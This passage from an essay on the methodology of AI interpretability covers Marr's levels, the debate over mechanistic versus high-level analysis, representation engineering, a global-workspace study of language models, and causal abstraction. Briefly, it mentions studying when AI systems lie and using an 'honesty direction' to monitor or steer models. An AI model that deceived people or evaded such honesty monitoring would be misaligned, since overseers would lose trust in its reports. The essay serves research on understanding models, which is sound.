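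These two readings are compatible, because training and the trained network are different things to explain. Circuits are harder to place. Davies and Khakzar treat the search for circuits as the study of algorithms, while He, Achterberg and colleagues place it at the level of implementation. A good circuit study describes both the algorithm and its implementation. The account of the string-closing circuit, for example, gives a procedure (find the opening quote and copy its type) and lists the neurons and attention heads that carry it out. "Implementation" is also relative, because the neurons that implement the algorithm are themselves only numbers that a computer chip calculates.

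In 2024, He, Achterberg and colleagues judged that most interpretability research had focused on implementation, some had begun to address algorithms, and the computational level was relatively neglected. In their example of deception, researchers working at the computational level would ask what counts as lying for an AI system and which inputs lead it to lie. A team that skipped these questions might find a circuit without knowing its function.

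### An argument for starting at the top

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in their 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, arguing that the mechanistic approach rests on a mistake. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can easily reduce a complex system, with its countless weak, nonlinear connections, to simple mechanisms.
2. Today's AI models are complex systems.
3. Therefore nobody can easily reduce the behaviour of these models to simple mechanisms.
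4. Scientists make progress on other complex systems by starting from their higher-level properties.
5. Therefore interpretability researchers should start from higher-level properties too.

The first premise relies on emergence. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe emergent properties as ones that appear at a certain level of complexity and are absent with fewer of the same components. For example, a single water molecule is not liquid. But physicists can explain why water is liquid by describing how its molecules attract one another, so this kind of emergence does not prevent reduction. A stronger kind, in which a property did not follow from the parts and their arrangement, would prevent it. Neural networks have no such properties, since their weights and inputs determine their outputs.

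A third possibility, more troubling for interpretability, is that a behaviour might follow from the parts only through the full computation. Researchers could then predict the behaviour by running the network but could not explain it in simpler terms. They can only find out whether a simpler explanation exists by looking for one, as they did successfully for modular addition.

He, Achterberg and colleagues also appeal to emergence, using flocks of birds as an example. They point out that nobody could discover the rule "steer to the average heading of your neighbours" by studying one bird alone. But the rule still applies to individual birds. In 1987, Craig Reynolds simulated realistic flocks by giving each bird a few rules of this kind. Researchers may have to watch the flock to find the rule, but the rule then explains the flock's behaviour by what individual birds do.

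Hendrycks and Hiscott draw an analogy with meteorologists, who do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere. Forecasters' computer models divide the atmosphere into cells, which are far larger than molecules but smaller than most of the weather systems being predicted, and apply the laws of fluid motion to each cell. Storms emerge from this calculation rather than being its starting point. The analogy is a good reason not to start with single weights, but few interpretability researchers start there anyway, and it does not show how far above that level they should start.

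Hendrycks and Hiscott support the second premise with the finding that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that the organisation of the components matters more than the components in isolation. Mechanists would agree, since they consider organisation part of a mechanism. A complex system can also do some things in simple ways. Thompson notes in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that an explanation is of a particular phenomenon, not of an object or system. For example, the human body is complex, but physiologists can explain fairly simply how the heart pumps blood.

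The conclusion in step 3 may therefore hold for only some of a language model's behaviours. Hendrycks and Hiscott's best evidence for it is a 2023 case in which Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

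Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that because drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another, we should not expect to spell out the reasoning of an equally complex model. This argument is less convincing, because a researcher can inspect and change every activation in a network, while a driver has no access to her own neurons. The comparison is a better reason to distrust a model's account of its own reasoning than to stop examining the model.

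The fourth premise is broadly right that scientists start with high-level properties. Marr recommended starting there, but he did not recommend stopping there. Hendrycks and Hiscott believe that high-level analysis is often enough, and that detailed inspection can be unnecessary or misleading. Whether it is enough depends on what people want to know. Physiologists could describe the nerve impulse without knowing about channels, but they could not have explained why a drug that blocks one kind of channel changes the impulse.

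Their second argument is that about a decade of the field's methods aroused excitement and then disappointed, with returns they call "roughly nonexistent". Some of their examples do not support this argument well. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to an output, and some of them barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model. That is a serious failure, but Davies and Khakzar class saliency maps with behaviourism, because the maps explain outputs by inputs rather than by internal processes. In another example, researchers thought they knew what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but their sample of texts was too narrow, and a different set showed a different pattern.

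Criticism of sparse autoencoders is fairer. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving them lower priority after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. But it is not obvious that the level of analysis caused these results, since an autoencoder's directions are patterns across many neurons, as are the units of analysis that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead.

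### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers can safely dismiss the charge that their field is reductionist, because mechanisms are nested. An activity treated as simple at one level has its own mechanism at the level below. For example, one neuroscientist studying a circuit can treat the firing of a neuron as a basic step, while another can explain that firing in terms of ion channels. Neither account is more mechanistic than the other, and the lower-level one is not more real or important.

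The account of modular addition is a good answer to a charge of explanatory reductionism, because it shows that mechanistic research need not end at the level of weights. Williams and colleagues also reject the contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour. Following the philosopher William Bechtel, they recommend looking "down, around and up". They want researchers to map a model's errors and breakdowns carefully before proposing a mechanism for them.

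But the reply does not address the complaint about slow progress. Hendrycks and Hiscott could drop the word "reductionist" and still argue that years of work on neurons, circuits and autoencoders have produced little of use, and that funders should support something else. Only useful results from that work could answer this argument. The reply does narrow the dispute. If mechanistic explanation isn't tied to one level, then work on high-level representations can be mechanistic too, and the two sides disagree mainly about which level to study first.

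### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

An experiment from neuroscience bears on this choice. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular methods for analysing brain data to a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulator that tracks the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, although they simulated only each game starting up.

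They knew what a satisfying answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the adder, which adds the numbers in two registers (small internal stores). The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped every game. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. The transistors perform simple functions, such as those in an adder, and none is specialised for a game, but an incautious scientist might have concluded from these results that one was specific to Donkey Kong. Other methods gave similarly misleading or uninformative results.

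| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing activity with the screen | Some transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel | The five examples shown are not directly related to brightness |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator (a store for results), but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | Each affects the other |
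| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that track the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

Jonas and Kording had complete data and could intervene on any transistor, but their methods lacked a hypothesis about the chip's organisation. They remark that scientists could test the right structure fairly easily if they had a way to hypothesise it. Someone who understood binary numbers could look for an adder by controlling the inputs to a region of the chip and checking its outputs. Jonas and Kording also think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

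The experiment supports Marr's advice to start by working out what a system computes. It gives less support to Hendrycks and Hiscott, because several of the methods that failed were high-level. Jonas and Kording averaged activity over whole regions and looked for patterns across all the transistors at once, and neither approach revealed how the chip worked. The map of individual transistors, however, made an accurate simulation possible. The experiment did not include interchange interventions, which require a researcher to propose in advance what an internal state stands for.

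### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred alternative is representation engineering, which Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others introduced in 2023. It studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons or circuits. In a simple version, a researcher records a model's activations on honest and dishonest answers and subtracts one average from the other:

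v = mean(h | honest) − mean(h | dishonest)

The researcher can then monitor honesty by measuring how far a new activation points along v, or try to increase it by steering the model along v. Neither step requires knowing which weights produce the pattern or which later components respond to it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that since 2023 they and their colleagues have used representation engineering to make models more honest and more resistant to adversarial attacks, to remove knowledge with dangerous uses, and to edit models' values. These claims come from people who helped to develop the method, and the essay gives no figures for them. Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise sparse autoencoders for performing worse than a simple baseline but do not compare representation engineering with one. Their examples show that the approach has several possible uses, but not that it has outperformed mechanistic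 work.

Successfully controlling a model would also only partly explain its behavior. "The model told the truth because its honesty direction was active" leaves the same gaps as "the model refuses because layer twelve encodes harmfulness".

### A workspace in a language model

The most ambitious recent work at this level is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic announced in July in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether Anthropic's Claude models contain something with the same function. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

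Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words that an activation disposes the model to produce, now or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activation h change the activations in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, and then computed

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here norm is a rescaling step, W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to score possible next tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own direction at each layer.

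Some of the results are descriptive. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. It showed meaningful words like these from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Typically about 25 lens directions were active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can combine to form.

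The lens is built from causal effects averaged over other prompts, so a word's appearance in it does not show that the model is using that word on the current prompt. In one experiment, for example, the model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. After the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French", the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

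That exchange is a causal test, and so are most of the other important experiments. To make a swap, the researchers compute

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V contains the two lens directions, c is the amount of each in the activation, and σ exchanges the two amounts. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited version contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, swaps of this kind produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

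The "ant" direction might simply contain some of the answer "6", so Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

They also asked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the difference into its J-space component, which explained roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. They ran the comparison on 90 prompts.

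| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| The J-space components | 61% |
| The remainders | 28% |
| The remainders, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

So a small part of the activation accounted for most of the effect, and the rest seemed to work largely through it. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

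These results are good evidence that certain kinds of reasoning in these models causally depend on a small set of representations. The researchers did not need to trace the circuits that write to or read from those representations first. This high-level claim has gaps, however, and some are hard to fill without a lower-level account. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in a range of prompts, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer, rising to 101 when they doubled the strength. Swaps of number words failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or its representation of a number may not match the lens direction for that word. More swaps with the same directions would probably not show which explanation is right, but tracing how the model calculates with small numbers might.

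Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space. They did find part of the mechanism that passes its contents along, a low-level finding that adds to the high-level explanation without replacing it. They identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that seemed best suited to copying J-space directions from one position to another. When they planted a concept in the model's activations and asked what it noticed, the model reported the concept 54% of the time. Disabling those heads lowered the rate to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

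In a commentary that Anthropic invited, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, accept many of the functional similarities between the model and the brain but point out differences in implementation (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with other processing, and the model largely lacks the brain's self-sustaining loops of activity. They consider details about neurons important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine could process information consciously, so on their view the same high-level account can need a low-level one for the first purpose but not for the second.

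They also thought that an early draft had not demonstrated "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the workspace in brains. They proposed presenting the model with stimuli of graded strength, and later analyses in the paper come close to this. Gurnee and colleagues filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the embeddings of two countries. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly as they varied the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it switched sharply from one country to the other. Here an existing theory suggested what to measure and where in the network a change might occur, whereas Jonas and Kording had no comparable prediction to test on their chip.

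### Laws of learning

The workspace paper concerns trained networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues proposed a theory of training itself, which they call learning mechanics. It would explain how networks' internal representations, final weights and performance arise, mostly through overall statistics rather than the details of any one network. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to support each other.

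Training repeatedly adjusts the weights θ to reduce a measure of error L:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L shows how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Since this update rule is known exactly, Simon and colleagues think the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not hidden information. They argue that it can be overcome, citing simplified networks that mathematicians can solve completely, limits such as infinite width, and simple empirical laws, including scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and data.

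Linear networks with several layers are among the solvable cases. The smallest has two weights and computes w₂w₁x. Suppose it has to learn to multiply its input by s. Let a = w₁w₂ be the multiplication it currently performs, and suppose the two weights start out equal. With very small training steps and squared error, a changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

If a starts close to zero, it grows slowly at first because it is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. Starting from a = 0.01, the network gets halfway to s = 1 after about 2.3 units of time, and halfway to s = 2 after about 1.3, so it learns the stronger relationship sooner. Starting with smaller weights would lengthen the initial delay.

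This explanation fits Hempel's account, because the learning curve follows from a general law and the starting conditions. It also avoids the barometer problem, since researchers can change the starting weights and check that the delay changes as predicted. An empirical scaling law may predict performance very accurately, but as long as nobody knows why it holds, it is closer to a phenomenal model.

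Simon and colleagues want to explain such laws. Their first requirement is that the theory start from a first-principles description of training, and that any assumptions made along the way eventually follow from that description. In Nagel's terms, they are aiming for a reduction, even though the resulting laws would rarely mention individual weights. The theory would describe the learning process, to which Hamrick and Mohamed applied Marr's levels, so it would answer different questions from a study of one trained model. It might explain why models of a certain kind learn to recognise dangerous requests at a particular stage of training, but researchers would still have to examine an individual model to find out why it refused a harmless request.

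## Causal abstraction as a test of high-level explanations

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside a language model, and the result fits a simple causal model in which the prompt determines an animal and the animal determines the number of legs. The experiment does not establish what must be true of a network for such a model to describe it correctly, but the theory of causal abstraction offers a definition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this theory to explain what it takes for any system, whether a network or a brain, to carry out an algorithm.

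### Matching interventions at two levels

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one. The rule computes the variable's value from the values of other variables, called its parents.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, either sameness or difference. The correct answer is "yes" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces. It is also "yes" for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling face and a frowning face, because the objects differ within each pair. The correct answer is "no" for a diamond and a square followed by two smiling faces.

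A small circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, can solve this task. The variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1, meaning "yes", if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Running the circuit means setting the inputs and applying the rules in order.

An intervention, as in Woodward's and Pearl's theories, replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. For example, setting B₂ to 1 cuts it off from A₃ and A₄, so C depends only on the first pair.

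Now let L be a low-level causal model, such as a network with all its neurons, and H a high-level one, such as the circuit. Comparing them requires two translations. The alignment map τ turns states of L into states of H, and a second map, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The two maps form an exact transformation if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Run(L_i) is the state L ends up in when somebody carries out i. The equation means that two routes lead to the same result. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the final state, or translate the intervention first and run the circuit. The maps may leave some of the network's states and interventions untranslated, but they must reach every state of H and every intervention on it that the comparison covers.

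Constructive abstraction adds to this definition the requirement that the circuit's variables correspond to separate parts of the network. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to no group. A separate map for each group turns the values of its variables into a value of the corresponding high-level variable. If these maps together form an exact transformation, H is a constructive abstraction of L.

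### A network that checks for equality

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every neuron turns negative sums into zero, which the formulas below write as ReLU(n) = max(0, n). The first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

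The second computes

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

and the output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, the neurons h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If x₁ and x₂ differ, one neuron is 1 and the other is 0. So the sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one, and h₃ + h₄ works the same way for the second pair. The output is 0.01 if exactly one of these sums is 1, and 0 otherwise.

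The alignment assigns each input xᵢ to Aᵢ, the pair (h₁, h₂) to B₁, the pair (h₃, h₄) to B₂, and the output y to C. B₁ counts as 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ when h₃ = h₄, and C when y is 0 or less. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

In the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the two values in each pair differ. The interchange intervention uses a second input, (1, 1, 0, 0), where the values in each pair match, so all four neurons in the first hidden layer are 0. It copies the values of h₁ and h₂ from the second run into the first. In the circuit, this sets B₁ to 1 and leaves B₂ at 0.

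| | Ordinary run | After the interchange |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Sum before the last ReLU | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 |
| y | 0 | 0.01 |
| C, translated from y | 1 | 0 |
| B₁, B₂ in the circuit | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C in the circuit | 1 | 0 |

The network and the circuit give the same output both times. They also do so on every other interchange of this kind, because h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ can each only be 0 or 1, and y is positive only when the two sums differ.

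The example depends on the sign of the last two weights. If they were +0.99, the ordinary run would give y = 1.98, which translates to C = 0, but the circuit outputs 1.

The match also depends on leaving some states untranslated. Suppose someone set both h₁ and h₂ to 1, which no input can do, while the second pair matched. Since h₁ = h₂, B₁ would be 1 under the alignment, and the circuit would output 1. But the network would output 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which translates to 0. The match therefore holds only for values that the network reaches on some input.

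Within those limits, the alignment gives "encodes" a testable meaning. Saying that h₁ and h₂ encode whether the first two inputs are equal means that they vary with that equality and that the rest of the network uses them as the circuit uses B₁. The interchange made the network misrepresent its input. It processed 1 and 0 as if they were equal and gave the wrong answer the circuit predicts.

### Finding an alignment in a trained network

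The circuit's variables are harder to find in networks that learn the task. Geiger and colleagues report earlier work in which researchers trained networks on a version of the task and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for those variables. They found none, because training had spread each variable over neurons that also carried others. But they did find the circuit's structure when they rotated the space of activations, which means describing the same activations along new axes.

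Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. Neither holds a, but half their sum equals a. To change a to a′ without changing b, a researcher sets the two neurons to a′ + b and a′ − b.

Geiger and colleagues include such steps in their account, which says that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some reversible translation of its variables. Distributed alignment search, the method used in the earlier work, learns a translation by gradient descent. It adjusts the new axes until interchange interventions along them have the effects expected under the algorithm.

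Researchers usually score the result by its interchange-intervention accuracy. They draw a set of new test cases, each with a base input and one or more other inputs to copy values from, and carry out the matching interventions on the network and the algorithm. The accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree:

accuracy = (cases in which the network's output equals the algorithm's) / (all cases)

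If they agreed in 950 of 1,000 cases, the accuracy would be 95%. For the hand-built equality network, it is 100%. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50%.

### When the translation does the work

The result of the test depends on which translations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that solves the same task differently. Its variable D₁ checks whether the first two inputs are equal. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Nothing uses D₁, so removing it would not change any answer.

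Yet there is a reversible translation from this circuit to the original one. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), D₁ is 0 and D₂ is 1, so B₁ and B₂ are both 0, as in the original circuit. To set B₁ to 1 while keeping B₂ at 0, a researcher has to change D₁ to 1 and D₂ to 0. The output then becomes 0, as the original circuit predicts, but only because the researcher overwrote D₂, which already held the answer.

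Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen very generally. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
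- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some reversible translation. The match covers all the interventions researchers normally test, namely those that use only values the network reaches on some input or after another such intervention.

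The proof uses the fact that a real number can take uncountably many values, far more than there are inputs. A translation can therefore store which input the network received in every one of its new coordinates. One coordinate stands for B₁ and another for B₂, and each contains more than enough information to determine its variable. When a researcher copies one coordinate from a different input, they create a mixture that no single input produces. The translation has to turn this mixture back into an activation, and no ordinary run constrains which one. Sutter and colleagues choose an activation from which the later layers produce the output the algorithm requires. There are enough unused activations to do this for every mixture.

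Such a map is in effect a huge table of answers, and it requires numbers of unlimited precision, which no computer has. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map for a real network, so Sutter and colleagues tested this separately.

Their first experiments used a small network trained on the equality task, with each object given as a list of four numbers. They compared using no translation, a linear translation (essentially a rotation), and a non-linear translation computed by a second, reversible neural network. With linear translations, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the equality variables were. With the non-linear translation, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex translation scored over 80%.

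They then turned to language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones ever learned the task. With the non-linear translation, accuracy was 100% on models with random weights. The largest model began to show some ability at the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer translation scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training.

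The theorem does not cover the random networks, because it assumes that the network solves the task. These results are in one way more worrying than the theorem, because a random network has not learned which name comes next. The ability to predict the name must have come from the translation, which Sutter and colleagues had trained to produce the right answers.

The experiments also suggest that some algorithms can't be matched to the network in practice. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first object into an internal variable and works out the answer from there. In theory a matching translation should exist, but accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of translation tested. The paper suggests that the translation network was too small, since the information did seem to be present in the activations.

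### An older argument about rocks

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that, on a naive view of computation, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun might pass through four physical states. If we label the first and third states "A" and the other two "B", then on that view the rock runs a program whose states go A, B, A, B.

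The usual answer is that the labels must also correctly describe what the system would have done under other conditions. The labels on the rock fail this test because they describe only what it actually did. David Chalmers added that a system's state must divide into parts whose causal relations mirror the program's.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger form of the old argument. The theorem's translations divide the network's state into parts and give the right result for every intervention they cover, so Chalmers's answer does not rule them out. But the theorem is weaker in another respect, because it applies only to systems that already solve the task and keep all the information about their inputs. It therefore gives no reason to believe that rocks compute.

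### Two ways to avoid triviality

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence that, if any translation is allowed, a network that meets the assumptions really implements every algorithm for its task. The translation gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms, and a purely interventionist view of causation requires nothing more. But they deny that every true statement of this kind explains much. They point out that people rarely want to understand one fixed set of inputs and outputs, and usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. An algorithm explains the system's behaviour well only if it helps them predict this.

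Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and psychologists conclude that she uses the equality circuit. They should then expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the circuit was the wrong explanation of her ability. For neural networks, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others on a task in which a language model judges whether a price lies between two numbers. Finding the relevant variables with linear translations helped predict how models would handle variants of the task, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

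The experiments on names show how this standard could work. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear translations succeeded on new sentences when the names had appeared in the translations' training data, but accuracy was low when they tested on a different set of names. A translation that captured how the model tracks names should not depend so heavily on the particular names.

This reply makes "the network implements this algorithm" a very weak claim, since it is true of every rival algorithm as well. It also makes whether an algorithm explains a network depend on which new cases people care about, so two researchers could reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. Geiger and colleagues also say that for a single, precisely defined behaviour, it is hard to see what more anyone could demand than a causal match under translation. That is difficult to accept for the circuit with the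 idle variable, because someone who only cared about its sixteen possible inputs might still want to know which of its parts produce the answer, and D₁ is not one of them.

The alternative is to allow only linear translations, which Sutter and colleagues note avoids the triviality problem. A linear translation can rotate and stretch the space of activations, but it cannot send each mixture of coordinates to an activation of the researcher's choice. The restriction also excludes the translation between the two circuits, B₂ = 1 − D₁ − D₂ + 2D₁D₂, because the product D₁D₂ makes it non-linear.

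There is also some reason to think linear translations are the right ones. Layers work with weighted sums of activations, so later layers can easily use information that is linearly available. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear translation rose over training roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope if this accuracy measured something real.

Using only linear translations assumes that they can isolate any variable a network stores, which may be false. If they could not isolate a variable, researchers would wrongly conclude that the network did not use it. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found such a case in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The networks stored each symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction, so symbols at different positions were layered like an onion.

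It is unclear how common non-linear representations are in language models. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly, including Jennifer White's finding that non-linear probes recover sentence structure better than linear ones. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained language model. Both can be true, because a probe can detect information that the model does not use. But most searches have used linear methods, so the failure to find a non-linear causal variable is weaker evidence against their existence than it sounds.

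However, the restriction applies only to the choice of axes, not to how a value is read off them. In the network that adds modulo 113, for example, numbers lie on circles. A linear translation can isolate the plane that contains a circle, and a separate rule can then convert positions in that plane into numbers. So the linear approach can still work when values are arranged along a curve.

Linear translations don't remove every doubt either. Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear translation can learn part of the task itself. They see no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case. A researcher can combine the two approaches by starting with linear translations, which are less able to create structure the model lacks, and then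 testing the result on names, currencies or sentence types that were not used to find it. A non-linear translation that passed such a test would also deserve to be taken seriously.

### Testing the tests on systems with known answers

Even with a sensible translation, a researcher needs a score to tell good explanations from bad ones. Nobody knows the right explanation for a trained network, so a high score is hard to check. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, avoided this problem by using ten simulated systems whose high-level explanations are already known. In one, the low level was a box of moving particles and the high level was a gas law. Another was the MOS 6502 processor that Jonas and Kording had studied, with transistors as the low level and logic gates or instructions as the high level. A third was a transformer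 whose weights a compiler had written so it would rank the numbers in a list.

For each system, the researchers built the alignment by hand and then made faulty versions by altering the explanation, the system or the alignment. They compared more than thirty scores. Some checked only whether the explanation and the system had the same outputs. Others compared their internal information or their responses to interventions. Only scores based on causal abstraction reliably separated the correct explanations from the faulty ones, and not all of those did.

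The differences were clearest in six small tests, each with a flaw that ordinary observation would miss. Interchange-intervention accuracy detected the flaw in only two of them. One weakness of the measure is that it compares outputs without checking the variables in between. An explanation can therefore be behaviourally faithful under intervention, getting every final answer right, and still be wrong about the steps that lead there.

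Méloux and colleagues propose a different score, the causal abstraction error. Leaving aside random noise in the system, and using the notation from the definition of an exact transformation, it is

error = average over i of D(Run(H_ω(i)), τ(Run(L_i)))

where D measures how far apart two states are and i ranges over randomly drawn interventions, including some that change several variables at once. If the two sides of the earlier equation always agree, the error is zero. The score can cover internal variables as well as outputs. It also includes interventions on parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is right that those parts are irrelevant, disturbing them should make no difference.

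This score detected all six flaws. A version that left the omitted parts alone missed two of them, including one in which an omitted variable affected the result. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct explanation from a faulty one, but rare errors take more. In the ranking transformer, one faulty explanation was wrong only when the first number in the list was also the smallest, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. By the same reasoning, it would take about 3,000 random interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one case in 1,000.

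Disturbing the omitted parts is a good idea, but it can also penalise correct explanations. The second hidden layer of the equality network has no counterpart in the circuit, yet the network's answer passes through it. In the ordinary run above, raising k₁ from 0 to 3 would change the output from 0 to 1.02 and turn a "yes" into a "no". Applied literally, the test would count this against the circuit. Researchers would have to distinguish parts omitted as irrelevant from parts omitted because they are intermediate steps between the explanation's variables.

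The study supports using causal abstraction to judge an explanation once someone has proposed an alignment. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it does not answer the triviality theorem. Their score takes the alignment as given, so an elaborate enough alignment could still pass. They also built their alignments for systems that people had designed or already understood, and even the transformer's weights came from a compiler rather than training. The score has not yet been shown to work as well on a trained language model.

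### Is this reduction?

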